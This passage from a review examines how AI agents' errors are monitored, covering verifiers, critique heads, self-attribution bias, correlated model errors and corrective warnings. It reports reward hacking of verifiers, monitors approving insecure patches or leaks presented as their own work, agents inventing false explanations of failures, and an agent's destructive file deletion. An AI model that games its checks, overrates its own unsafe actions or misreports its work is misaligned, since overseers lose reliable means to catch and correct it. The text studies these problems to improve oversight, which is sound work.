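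Process verifiers also have weaknesses in mathematics. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that they typically fail to generalise to problems harder than those in the standard training sets, and do worse than language models prompted to criticise each step. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that when a process verifier's score serves as the reward in training, the model can learn to exploit the verifier's systematic errors without reasoning any better.

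### Critique heads on a shared model

A separate verifier has to process the whole text again, while a critique head reuses computation that the agent's model has already done. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much computation this saves. Their monitors checked users' prompts, but not the model's answers, for requests for information about biological weapons. The results therefore concern detecting harmful content, not mistakes.

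The critique head was a copy of the final layer of a large model from the Claude 3 Sonnet family, retrained to complete a fixed addition to the prompt with either "harmful" or "not". The original model kept its own final layer, so its answers didn't change. The critique head was compared with several trained probes and with separate classifiers based on smaller models from the same family. The training set contained about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful.

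| Monitor | Added computation, as a share of the large model's | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| One retrained final layer | 4.25%* | Similar to a separate classifier costing 25% |
| Probe with a running average over tokens | 0.1%* | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe with a plain average over tokens | 0.1%* | Worse than a separate classifier costing 0.6% |

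The costs marked with asterisks are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of its models secret. The detection measure covers only false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, since a filter that blocks more than 10% of harmless prompts would be of little use. Retraining up to 16 layers instead of one did not clearly improve results, which suggests that the lower layers had already computed most of what the task needed.

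A monitor that needs little computation can also serve as the first stage of a cascade. If the first stage uses $c_1$ of computation per prompt, the second uses $c_2$, and a fraction $f$ of harmless prompts passes to the second stage, the average computation per harmless prompt is $c_1 + f c_2$. With the retrained layer first and a full copy of the large model second, sending on 3% of harmless prompts would take 4.25% + 3% = 7.25% of the large model's computation. Cunningham and colleagues found that such combinations could use less than a tenth of the computation of the full model alone without a significant loss in detection. They did not test the monitors against attackers trying to evade them.

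Two designs from 2026 apply the idea to errors. Both use an adapter, a small set of trainable weights that modifies the layers of an otherwise frozen model. In *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026), the model solves a problem and stores intermediate results for each token, as language models usually do. A special token then switches on the adapter, which reads the stored results. A small output layer turns the final hidden state into a correctness score. The token can go anywhere in the text, so the method can also score unfinished work. The training labels come from the final answer, as in Cobbe and colleagues' verifier.

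The critic in *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) checks tool calls. It is the agent's own frozen model with an adapter added. While the agent writes a call, the critic processes the same tokens in parallel, and the system ignores its output. When the call is complete, a trigger token prompts the critic to write a verdict: the call is fine, it uses the wrong tool, or a named parameter is ungrounded. The critic shares the agent's weights but needs its own pass through the layers, so it saves less computation than a retrained final layer, though its warnings are more specific. If the verdict names a parameter, such as a folder path or account number, the harness can ask the user about it instead of stopping with a general warning.

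### A critique before the score

Some verifiers write an explanation before giving their score. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes one from 2025, GenPRM, that does this before labelling a step as correct or incorrect. Writing first lets the verifier redo a calculation, and the solver can use the explanation to see what to fix. But a verifier can invent its explanation even when its score is right.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, ran into this problem at the Chinese company DeepSeek. They collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. They then trained a verifier by reinforcement learning to list a proof's faults and give it a score $s'$, with a reward of

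$$1 - |s' - s|$$

where $s$ is the mathematicians' score. The reward depends only on the score, so a verifier that gives a flawed proof 0 earns full marks even if the fault it describes doesn't exist.

To close this gap, mathematicians also graded the verifier's critiques, and Shao and colleagues used the grades to train a meta-verifier, which judges whether the faults in a critique are real and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average quality of the critiques, as graded by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. Because the meta-verifier's grades also helped set the reward, some of the gain could come from critiques that earn higher grades without being more accurate.

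### Training one model to solve and to verify

Shao and colleagues found that when the model checked its own proofs, which is the simplest arrangement, it tended to call them correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. *FABSVer* (2026) reports similar overconfidence in models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers. It describes the usual remedy as training the same model to both solve and verify.

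DeepSeek trained its model to verify first and then continued from that model to train the proof generator. The generator writes a proof, followed by a critique of it and a score $s'$. The verifier scores the proof as $s$, and meta-verification grades the critique as $m$. If the text has the required format, the reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

The table shows the reward when the critique gets the full grade, $m = 1$.

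| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

For a given proof, the model gets the most reward by scoring it accurately. It can raise its reward further by finding and fixing flaws in the proof before it finishes.

The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded the proofs, so these results don't depend on the model's own grading. For each problem, the model began with 64 proofs and wrote 64 critiques of each. It then used the critiques to revise the best proofs, stopping after 16 rounds or once a proof passed all 64 checks. Every fully solved problem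 had a proof that passed all 64, and on the others the model usually identified real faults.

That is good evidence that one model can learn both jobs, but it doesn't show how often a single self-check would catch an error, which matters more to an agent that has to decide quickly whether to run a command. The labels are also a concern, because in the last two rounds of training they came entirely from the verifier and meta-verifier. They agreed well with expert judgments in spot checks, but if both models missed a flaw in a proof, that proof would be labeled correct in the training data.

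Learning to verify may also help a model solve problems, as *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports. In one part of the training, the model judges one of its own solutions to a problem. It earns a reward if its verdict matches the answer key, but gets none for solving the problem.

### A monitor inside a planner

Giving a model a separate role can also work without any training. *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (Mondal, Webb and Momennejad, 2023) starts from the observation that language models often plan routes between rooms that aren't connected, but recognise these routes as invalid when asked about them separately. Its Modular Agentic Planner divides planning among several copies of GPT-4, each with its own instructions and usually a few examples. An Actor proposes moves, a Monitor checks them, and other modules set subgoals, predict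 the results of moves and estimate the distance to the goal.

One of their tests was a text version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, with numbers in three lists. A player may move only the last number in a list, and only to a list whose numbers are all smaller. The Monitor receives these rules, the current lists and a proposed move. Suppose that list B contains 1 and list C contains 0 and 2, in that order. If the Actor proposes moving 0 from C to B, the Monitor rejects the move on both counts, since 0 is not last in its list and B already contains a larger number. Its explanation goes back to the Actor, which proposes something else. Mondal and colleagues removed one component at a time to measure what each contributed:

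| Version | Problems solved | Invalid moves |
|---|---|---|
| Complete planner | 74% | 0% |
| Without subgoals | 50% | 0% |
| Without looking several moves ahead | 32% | 0% |
| Without the Monitor | 27% | 31% |

The Monitor clearly matters, but part of the drop to 27% follows from the scoring, which counts a problem as solved only if the plan contains no invalid moves. Mondal and colleagues also examined the six problems that the complete planner failed in one run, and found that the Monitor had made no mistakes. In all six, the planner made moves that brought it no closer to the goal, and in five it returned to an earlier position. The Monitor accepted those moves because they were legal, and it reliably detects broken rules, not bad plans. A few lines of ordinary code could also check these rules, so the Monitor's perfect record is weak evidence of how it would perform on tasks whose rules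 nobody can write down in full.

Mondal and colleagues liken the Monitor to the anterior cingulate cortex because of that region's role in conflict monitoring. *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, the Nature Communications version of the paper, also lists conflict monitoring among its inspirations. The resemblance is loose, because the Monitor compares one proposed move with written rules and doesn't measure competition between responses. It is closer to the comparison account of the error-related negativity, although it works before the action rather than after.

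### A small model that watches a larger one

*Meta-R1* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses Nelson and Narens's division between an object-level and a meta-level. The object-level is a reasoning model with 14 or 32 billion parameters, and the meta-level is a smaller model with 1.5 or 3 billion. The small model first restates the problem and judges its difficulty, which determines how the large model should reason and how many steps it may take. While the large model works, the small one looks for errors. When the steps run out, the system makes the large model answer.

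Monitoring begins with counting words. Some words, such as "let" and "assume", are typical of derivations, and others, such as "wait" and "alternatively", often accompany a change of approach. For each passage $C$ and each set of words $\mathbb{T}$, the system computes

$$\rho = \frac{N(C, \mathbb{T})}{|C|}$$

where $N$ is the number of words from the set and $|C|$ the passage's length in tokens. Six uses of "wait" in 200 tokens give 0.03, which would trigger a check if the threshold were 0.02. A check also takes place if too many passages have gone by without one. The small model then looks for particular faults, such as a calculation error or reasoning that goes round in circles. If it finds one, the system inserts its advice into the large model's text by forcing the next tokens to be the words of the advice.

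With the 1.5-billion-parameter monitor, the 14-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems rose from 84.0% to 85.7%, and it wrote about a third fewer tokens. Removing the monitoring stage lowered accuracy from 95.9% to 94.5% on school problems and from 94.5% to 93.8% on MATH-500, a difference of three or four problems out of 500. Monitoring accounts for most of the small gain in accuracy, and the shorter answers come from the other two stages. This comparison removes the word counts, the checks and the advice together, so it can't show whether the counts pick out the passages that contain errors or whether checks at random moments would work as well.

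### Is there a monitor behind the name?

Names borrowed from the brain don't reveal what a component does. In *PsychoAgent*, Amanlou, Abed Azad and colleagues (2026) also describe a controller inspired by the anterior cingulate cortex, but it weighs emotionally charged memories against other pressures on an agent's response rather than looking for errors. They say the analogy is only functional. In other systems, the named function may not exist.

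*Real Computation or Merely Naming?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) audited an open-source agent system with 25 modules named after cognitive mechanisms, including theory of mind and causal reasoning. In 18 modules, the value the module computed never reached any output. The other seven got partial credit. Four reached the output only as decoration, such as a text prefix, and three discarded their results, left them unread or reported success without acting. None of the 25 influenced control flow, meaning what the program does next.

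The module closest to an error monitor was called "self-awareness". It measured hallucination by counting keywords, calculated a confirmation-bias score but always returned zero, and set its uncertainty level at random. Another module, the "global workspace", returned the same consciousness score, 0.3867, for 200 different inputs. Ordinary tests can miss such faults because the code runs without crashing and other parts of the program may call it.

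Chen and colleagues also ran experiments on 11 of the modules, with predictions fixed in advance for most of them. No result contradicted the verdicts from reading the code. Two modules worked once repaired, including a planner that went from solving 1 of 36 test tasks to solving all 36. The audit could therefore distinguish modules with a sound mechanism but broken connections from modules that lacked the mechanism they were named for.

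These numbers come from one system. Chen and colleagues also examined a second system but ran experiments on only one of its modules, where they found a real calculation that wasn't connected to its significance test. Their sample can't show how common empty modules are in other agents. Language models made the initial judgments, and nobody measured how consistent those judgments were, but the audit gives line numbers that others can check.

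The method applies more widely than the result. It asks four questions, which work for any component that its developers call a monitor:

1. What does it compute, and in which lines of code?
2. Is this a real algorithm, a table of fixed rules, a simple heuristic under a grander name, a placeholder, or a name that doesn't match the computation?
3. Does the result reach an output, by changing either what the system does next or what it returns?
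4. What side effects does it have? One memory module in the audited system reset the random-number generator for the whole program, which changed the results of other modules.

The third question needs some adaptation for oversight. A probe that alerts a person but never stops the agent would fail the strict version of this question, but it may still serve its purpose if the person reads the alerts. A monitor can also pass all four questions and still misidentify which actions are errors, so its accuracy must be measured separately.

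Meta-R1's word counts are a simple heuristic by the second question, but they pass the third because they trigger a check that adds advice to the large model's text. The Modular Agentic Planner's Monitor also passes the third question, except when ten rounds go by without an approved move. The planner then uses the Actor's last proposal, even though the Monitor has just rejected it.

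## Can a model judge its own actions fairly?

Models usually judge their own actions less reliably than the same actions in a neutral setting. When an agent's model also serves as its monitor, it can miss the agent's errors for either of two reasons. The agent and monitor share weights, so a false belief that caused an error is still present during the check. They may also share context, and the conversation so far contains the reasoning that made the action look right.

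Suppose an agent gets 10% of its steps wrong. A monitor that misses 20% of errors leaves 2% of all steps wrong and unflagged. If the agent's own model does the monitoring and misses 60% of its own errors, that figure rises to 6%. Assuming errors occur independently, the chance of finishing a 50-step run without an unflagged error is 36% with the first monitor and less than 5% with the second. The same model might miss only 20% of another model's errors, so testing it on other models' work wouldn't reveal the problem.

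### The same action in a different place

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's rating of an action depends on where the action appears in the conversation. In the baseline, the model saw the action in a user's message in a new conversation. In the "previous turn" format, the action was in the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" format, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply.

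The researchers evaluated ten models on four coding and tool-use datasets. In the first, the models wrote patches for real software issues, and test suites determined which patches were correct. In the second, the researchers planted comments in the code that asked for insecure changes, and kept only the patches that made those changes. The third consisted of 200 prewritten computer-use situations, half of them phishing or scam emails. In the fourth, an agent with access to a company's email could leak confidential documents.

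The table shows how well the ratings separated correct patches from incorrect ones, measured by AUROC. GPT-5 wrote all the patches.

| Where the patch appears | GPT-5 as monitor | Claude Sonnet 4 as monitor |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 | – |
| Monitor's previous turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Monitor's same turn | 0.89 | 0.99 |

When GPT-5's AUROC was 0.99, it rated the incorrect patch above the correct one in about one of every hundred pairs. At an AUROC of 0.89, it did so in about eleven. Its ratings rose more for incorrect patches than for correct ones, so the bias was largest on the patches a monitor is most needed to catch.

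In one setting with planted comments, monitors were five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when it appeared as their own work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

Telling the model who wrote a patch had little effect on its ratings. Average ratings typically stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or no author. Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating and found no consistent change in the bias.

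Tests on other models' outputs overrate a self-monitor, for the reason shown in the last column of the table. Developers often test a monitor on a fixed set of examples it did not write. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.99 on GPT-5's patches even when they were presented as its own earlier work, so a developer who ran only this test would conclude that presenting patches this way does no harm. The developer might also use these ratings to set the alarm threshold. Once deployed, the monitor would rate its own bad patches higher, and more of them would pass.

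The bias also appeared in the prewritten computer-use situations, so it isn't limited to a model's own output. But when the models judged essays they had not written, seven of the ten became harsher on average if the essay was presented as their own. The experiments used short, simple tasks, so they don't show how large the bias is after a hundred steps of real work.

### Errors that a model corrects only for others

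A model can also fail to correct its own errors when no one has asked it for a rating. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) inserted the same error into either a user's message or the model's own unfinished reply. In one example, the model corrected "1 + 1 is 3" in the user's message but not in its own reply.

Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

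A model that recovers from 60% of errors in the user's message and 20% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 1 − 20/60, or 67%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so in many cases the models could correct the error but did not start to do so unprompted.

The likely cause is the training data. Tsui found that in ordinary collections of example answers, the median example contained none of the words that typically introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two collections produced by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 such words. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples produced by reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76%.

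Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests, while Khullar and colleagues found that more reasoning did not reliably reduce self-attribution bias. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Tsui's models could correct an error while still working on the answer, whereas Khullar and colleagues' models had to rate finished work.

The 64.5% figure comes from inserted errors, so it isn't the share of a model's own errors that it could have caught. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They had the knowledge to correct at least that share, and possibly more, but the result suggests that models miss many of their own errors even when the errors are attributed to someone else.

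### Do judges favour their own work?

Researchers have studied self-preference, the tendency of models to rate their own outputs too highly, mostly in models that grade other models. Clear criteria don't remove this bias. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge whether outputs met requirements that a program could check, such as containing no commas or passing a software test. For requirements that the outputs had failed, they divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own outputs by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models.

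On the programming tasks, this ratio was about 20 for GPT-5, 6 for GPT-OSS-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5's high ratio is less alarming because 97% of its verdicts were right. A judge that passes 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own would also have a ratio of 20. Two of the twelve judges had ratios slightly below 1. On the instruction-following tasks, only two judges showed a statistically significant bias towards themselves.

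Such a gap can arise without favouritism, because a judge that could not solve a problem may also be unable to recognise a wrong solution to it, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge was just as likely to prefer the substitute to a better answer, its earlier choice was no evidence of self-preference. On average, the judge's uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. A smaller bias remained in several models.

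An error that a judge misses through uncertainty is as bad for the user whose files are at stake as one it misses through favouritism. The remedies differ, though, because hiding the author might reduce favouritism but doesn't help a judge that lacks the knowledge to recognise the error.

### Asking a model what it would do

An operator might also ask an agent in advance whether it would, for example, delete files without permission. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared such predictions with what 12 models did in nine behavioural evaluations. One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct answer in each school subject when the user objects. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual rates across situations, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means no linear relationship.

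| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about "capable AI agents in general", from the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' predictions about themselves, from the exact questions | 0.35 |

The models' descriptions of themselves mostly described AI assistants in general. When a model predicted behaviour from the exact questions, its predictions correlated almost as well with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27). The models were also biased in their own favour. Given only a description, they estimated their own rate of harmful behaviour at about 15 percentage points below that of AI agents in general.

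Larger models from three leading companies were not detectably more accurate about their own behavior than smaller ones, although the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement. These results concern general tendencies, so a model might still judge a particular command well. But given these results, an agent's claim that it would never break a rule is a poor reason to monitor it less.

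### A fresh conversation with the same weights

Khullar and colleagues measured bias relative to a check in a new conversation, so moving the check there removes that bias. But the model's weights stay the same, and they can cause errors on their own. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models answer questions about medical images, then judge the answers in a new conversation without being told which model wrote them. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers.

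Each model also judged the other models' wrong answers. All six were more likely to accept their own, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At those odds, a judge that accepts half of the other models' errors would accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

Jin and colleagues then asked the models to answer each question again without seeing the earlier answer. In 79% of the cases where the earlier answer was wrong, the new one repeated the error or was compatible with it. The models had no new information and seem to have misread the images in the same way.

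Human error monitoring also reuses the system that made the decision, but Rabbitt's participants could draw on evidence that arrived after their response. A language model that rereads the same text or image can do more computation, but it gets no new evidence. People are also biased towards their own decisions. Khullar and colleagues compare self-attribution bias to commitment bias, which leads people to put more into a failing plan because they started it, and to choice-supportive bias, which makes them remember their choices as better than they were. These biases look similar in behaviour, but that doesn't show that they have the same causes.

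A narrower question can help the model find evidence that it missed. Jin and colleagues compared the model's original answer with its second answer and looked for the smallest visible difference between them. For example, if one answer placed a finding on the left and the other on the right, the question was which side it was on. A fresh copy of the model answered this question without seeing either answer, and its observation decided the verdict. This caught 24% of the wrongly accepted answers but also overturned 12% of the rightly accepted ones. The method needs two answers that disagree, so it can't catch errors that the model repeats.

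### Different models, same mistakes

Another model can check the actions instead, and it usually does better. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan et al., 2025) paired 37 models as solvers and verifiers and measured the verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers its verifier accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when it checked those of an unrelated model family. Reasoning training made models worse at checking their own answers but better at checking those of other families.

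One reason may be that reasoning models already check their work while they solve a problem, which leaves fewer errors for a second check to find. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, compared with 1 to 2% for two older model families. But reasoning training also made models accept more of their own wrong answers, so having fewer errors left to find can't be the whole explanation. Lu and colleagues also found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the solver's answers were more similar to their own.

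Different models also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

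Results on forecasting support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research. Part of any such correlation comes from the events themselves, because a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

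Adding more models therefore helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. With $k$ judges and an average correlation $\bar\phi$ between their errors, the number of independent votes is roughly

$$n = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine model judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. Equivalent figures for human annotators ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 on the three datasets Kohli used. All nine models were wrong on the same 5.1% of items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than 0.1%. An answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, and some of the sentences are ambiguous, so not all of these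 are clear mistakes.

Models also fail on the same problems in mathematics, where answers are clearer. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition problems, and all 67 failed on 5.2% of them. That was only 17 problems, so the true rate could be from 3% to 8%. Voting among these models can't solve those problems, because none of the models found the right answer.

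### Accuracy or difference?

If an agent's operator has to choose between an accurate monitor and one that differs from the agent, accuracy often matters more. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two checkers that accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of all false claims. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

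$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two checkers each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, 1% of false claims would get past both. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, the share is 4.2%. A correlation of 0.26 lowers it to 3.3%, but if the second checker also accepts 15% of false claims instead of 10%, the share rises to 4.3%, which cancels the benefit of the lower correlation.

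Gorbett and colleagues measured the two correlations in this example, one within model families and one between them, using one kind of probe on 15 models. Choosing a model from a different family lowered the share of false claims that both probes accepted only slightly, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Reading activations instead of text didn't make the errors more independent either. Probes had fewer shared errors than text answers, 9.1% compared with 13.3%, but only because they were more accurate.

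This is compatible with the advantage that Lu and colleagues found for unrelated verifiers. Their verifiers judged solutions that another model had written, while both models in Gorbett and colleagues' experiments judged claims that neither had written. Together, the results support having another model check the agent's work, but they give little reason to accept a weaker checker just because it comes from a different company.

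### What the remedies give up

Of the available remedies, reviewing the work in a new conversation takes the fewest resources. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) found that a model reviewing only the finished work in a new session did better than one reviewing it twice in the original session, although the language of the review also differed between the two conditions. A new session needs more computation than continuing the original one because it can't reuse the intermediate results stored for that conversation. A reviewer that sees only a command also can't detect that the user prohibited it. The harness could pass on the user's instructions and the relevant tool results but leave out the agent's reasoning, so that the reviewer would see the rule without the agent's argument for breaking it.

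Using a different model as the judge adds the expense of running a second system, and if another company hosts it, the user's data may have to leave the agent's provider. The second model also can't directly use a probe fitted to the agent's activations. Training one model to both solve and verify, as DeepSeek did, avoids the second system, but the solver and verifier still share weights.

External checks, such as running software tests, can contradict a belief that every model shares. They work best where checking an answer is easier than solving the problem. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on mathematics and Sudoku than on factual questions, where the verifier needs much the same knowledge as the solver. But tests take time, cover only anticipated failures, and can do damage, as the test of Guillemot's deletion script did.

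Irreversible actions need a read-only check first. In the backup case, the harness could have listed the contents of `/c/Users/` before running `rm -rf`. The listing would have taken almost no time and shown the developer's own files. Somebody would still have to interpret it, though, and an agent that expected to see a misplaced copy might have mistaken the originals for one.

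## Does a warning help the agent correct itself?

An accurate warning helps only if the agent can then repair the error, and a false warning can make it abandon good work. In recent experiments, agents repaired few of their errors even after accurate warnings. Warnings have mainly helped agents that fail most of the time, and have badly harmed some that often succeed.

### Finding an error and repairing it

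*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides self-correction into three abilities: detecting an error, locating it and correcting it. An error monitor does the detecting and sometimes the locating. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) measured how much this helps. They collected 129 errors that agents had made in simulated tasks, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line, then restored the situation just after each error and let 12 models continue from there with different amounts of help.

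| Help given | Errors corrected | Complete recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% |
| A notice that an earlier action was wrong | 2% | 2% |
| The location of the wrong action | 2% | 2% |
| A description of the error and a repair plan | 11% | 5% |

For a complete recovery, the agent also had to finish the task and, if there was a user, tell the user about the error. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, corrected 21% of the errors without help, 27% when told where the error was, and 43% when given a plan. No other model corrected more than 5% without a plan. These rates are low partly because some errors were beyond repair. Dokme and colleagues found a working fix for only 57 of the 129 errors, but even among those 57, there were 12 that no model corrected.

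Even a perfect monitor would provide only notice of an error or its location, and this information made almost no difference for most models. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) reports that the location helped more on written reasoning. This may be because a written argument only needs rewriting from the wrong step onwards, while an agent also has to undo what its action changed.

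A probe's score, like a bare failure message, doesn't show what went wrong, so a warning based on it can also lead the agent to look for the wrong fault. *Honest Lying* (2026) reports that agents told only that they had failed invented plausible but wrong explanations in 32 to 82% of cases. The figure was 17% with unit tests, which show the wrong output and the input that produced it, though this was on a different kind of task.

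### When do warnings pay?

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a simple rule. Run an agent on the same tasks twice, once without warnings and once with them. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that fail without warnings, $r$ the share of these failures that the warnings rescue, and $d$ the share of the original successes that they spoil. The success rate then changes by

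$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

Warnings help if $pr$ is greater than $d - pd$. Adding $pd$ to both sides gives $p(r+d) > d$, or

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

In one batch of 100 questions from the experiments, the agent got 42 wrong and 58 right without warnings. With warnings, it corrected 7 of the failures ($r = 0.17$) but got 11 of the successes wrong ($d = 0.19$), so its accuracy fell by 4 percentage points. The break-even failure rate was 0.53, well above the actual 0.42.

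In a pilot with 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, the agent failed much more often. Here $p$ was 0.89, $r$ was 0.12 and $d$ was 0.56. The threshold is 0.56/0.68, or 0.82, so warnings should help, and the expected gain is

$$0.89 \times 0.12 - 0.11 \times 0.56 = 0.045$$

or about 4.5 percentage points. A success was more than four times as likely to be spoiled as a failure was to be rescued, but there were very few successes to spoil.

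The formula is exact for the tasks that supplied the rates but less reliable for predicting results on new tasks. In the full evaluation on 202 ALFWorld tasks, the agent failed 94% of the time without warnings. At that failure rate, the pilot's values of $r$ and $d$ predict a gain of 8 points, but the best variant gained only 2.8. The pilot had only about five successes per run of its 50 tasks, so its estimate of $d$ was rough.

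### An accurate critic that made agents worse

Vasudev and colleagues trained a critic with 0.6 billion parameters to predict from an unfinished run whether it would fail. The 7,636 training steps came from HotPotQA, where the agent combines facts from several documents, and GAIA, a set of tasks for a general assistant. On new tasks from these benchmarks, the critic reached an AUROC of 0.94. If it put the probability of failure above 60%, the system either undid the last action and let the agent try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. Each method ran with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence, which made four variants. The table compares each agent's success rate without the critic to its rate with the best variant.

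| Agent | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.0% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

MiniMax-M2.1 lost 26 points on HotPotQA and 30 on GAIA. Only the 2.8-point gain on ALFWorld is statistically convincing, and it's close to the smallest effect the experiment could detect.

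The critic interrupted good runs despite its high AUROC. In the batch of 100 questions, 78 runs had at least three interventions, although the agent failed only 42 questions without them. At least 36 of the 58 questions that it could answer by itself therefore triggered three or more interventions. On HotPotQA, in every run that failed with the critic but succeeded without it, the first intervention came within two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. One question asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent had the right name immediately but began to search after the critic intervened. The search triggered more interventions, and the agent ran out of steps without giving an answer. With the critic, the share of HotPotQA questions that MiniMax-M2.1 left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

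A larger critic did not solve the problem. With the same training settings, a 14-billion-parameter version had an AUROC of only 0.905, and the best of four versions of that size reached 0.927. Vasudev and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety of the training data. They also estimated the benefit of perfect prediction by intervening only in runs that had failed without the critic. On HotPotQA, success rose by just 4 to 8 percentage points. Dividing these gains by the failure rates shows that the agents corrected only 11 to 18% of their failing runs. The failed attempts to correct answers using probe signals had a similar limit.

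More detailed warnings had mixed effects. When the agent's own model wrote an explanation for each warning, Qwen-3-8B's success rate on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its rate without warnings, while MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. Vasudev and colleagues attribute such differences to how well each agent absorbs corrections, but their pooled counts of rescued and spoiled runs don't fit the success rates. Qwen and GLM had more rescued runs than spoiled ones, yet neither agent's success rate rose on the two benchmarks that the counts cover.

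The rule also applies to probes, critique heads and self-monitoring because it only compares outcomes with and without warnings, even though this critic is external to the agent's model. An internal monitor may flag different runs, and the agent may react differently to its warnings, so developers have to measure $r$ and $d$ for each combination of monitor, agent and response.

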